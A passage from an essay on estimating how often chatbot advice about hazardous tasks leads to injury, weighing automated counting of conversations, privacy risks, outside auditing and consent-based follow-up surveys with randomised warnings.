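Unlike hospitals and trials, developers have a record of how many people ask about a task. They could count the conversations about a particular repair or remedy, the users who later say they have started it, and those who later report an injury. These counts would give the first direct, if rough, estimate of how many attempts involve a chatbot. OpenAI has already estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so counting on a large scale is feasible.

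Rare injuries would be hard to identify automatically. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations mention a real injury from following the chatbot's advice. A program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. People would have to review the flagged conversations or a sample of them. The count would also miss anyone who never told the chatbot about the injury, including people too badly hurt to do so.

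The main objection to those reviews is privacy. The conversations could reveal illnesses, drug use or crimes, and linking them to hospital records would make them even more sensitive. People who ask AI about illegal drugs because they think it is anonymous might stop if they learned researchers could read their questions, and they would then lose any useful warnings they now get.

Publishing only totals and leaving out very small groups would reduce the risk to individuals, but someone would still need to check the cases. Developers have an interest in finding few injuries, so outside auditors would need enough access to test the counting method.

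Asking users for consent would be slower but easier to defend. A chatbot could invite users who ask about a hazardous task to answer a short survey a week later about whether they went ahead, what they would otherwise have done, and whether anyone got hurt. People who agree may be more careful than average, and those with the worst injuries may never reply. With enough volunteers, developers could randomly give some users the usual answer and others the same answer with clearer warnings and advice on when to stop. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would take 47,000 people, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Unlike a laboratory trial, such a study could follow people who had already decided to try something risky, without asking anyone else to.
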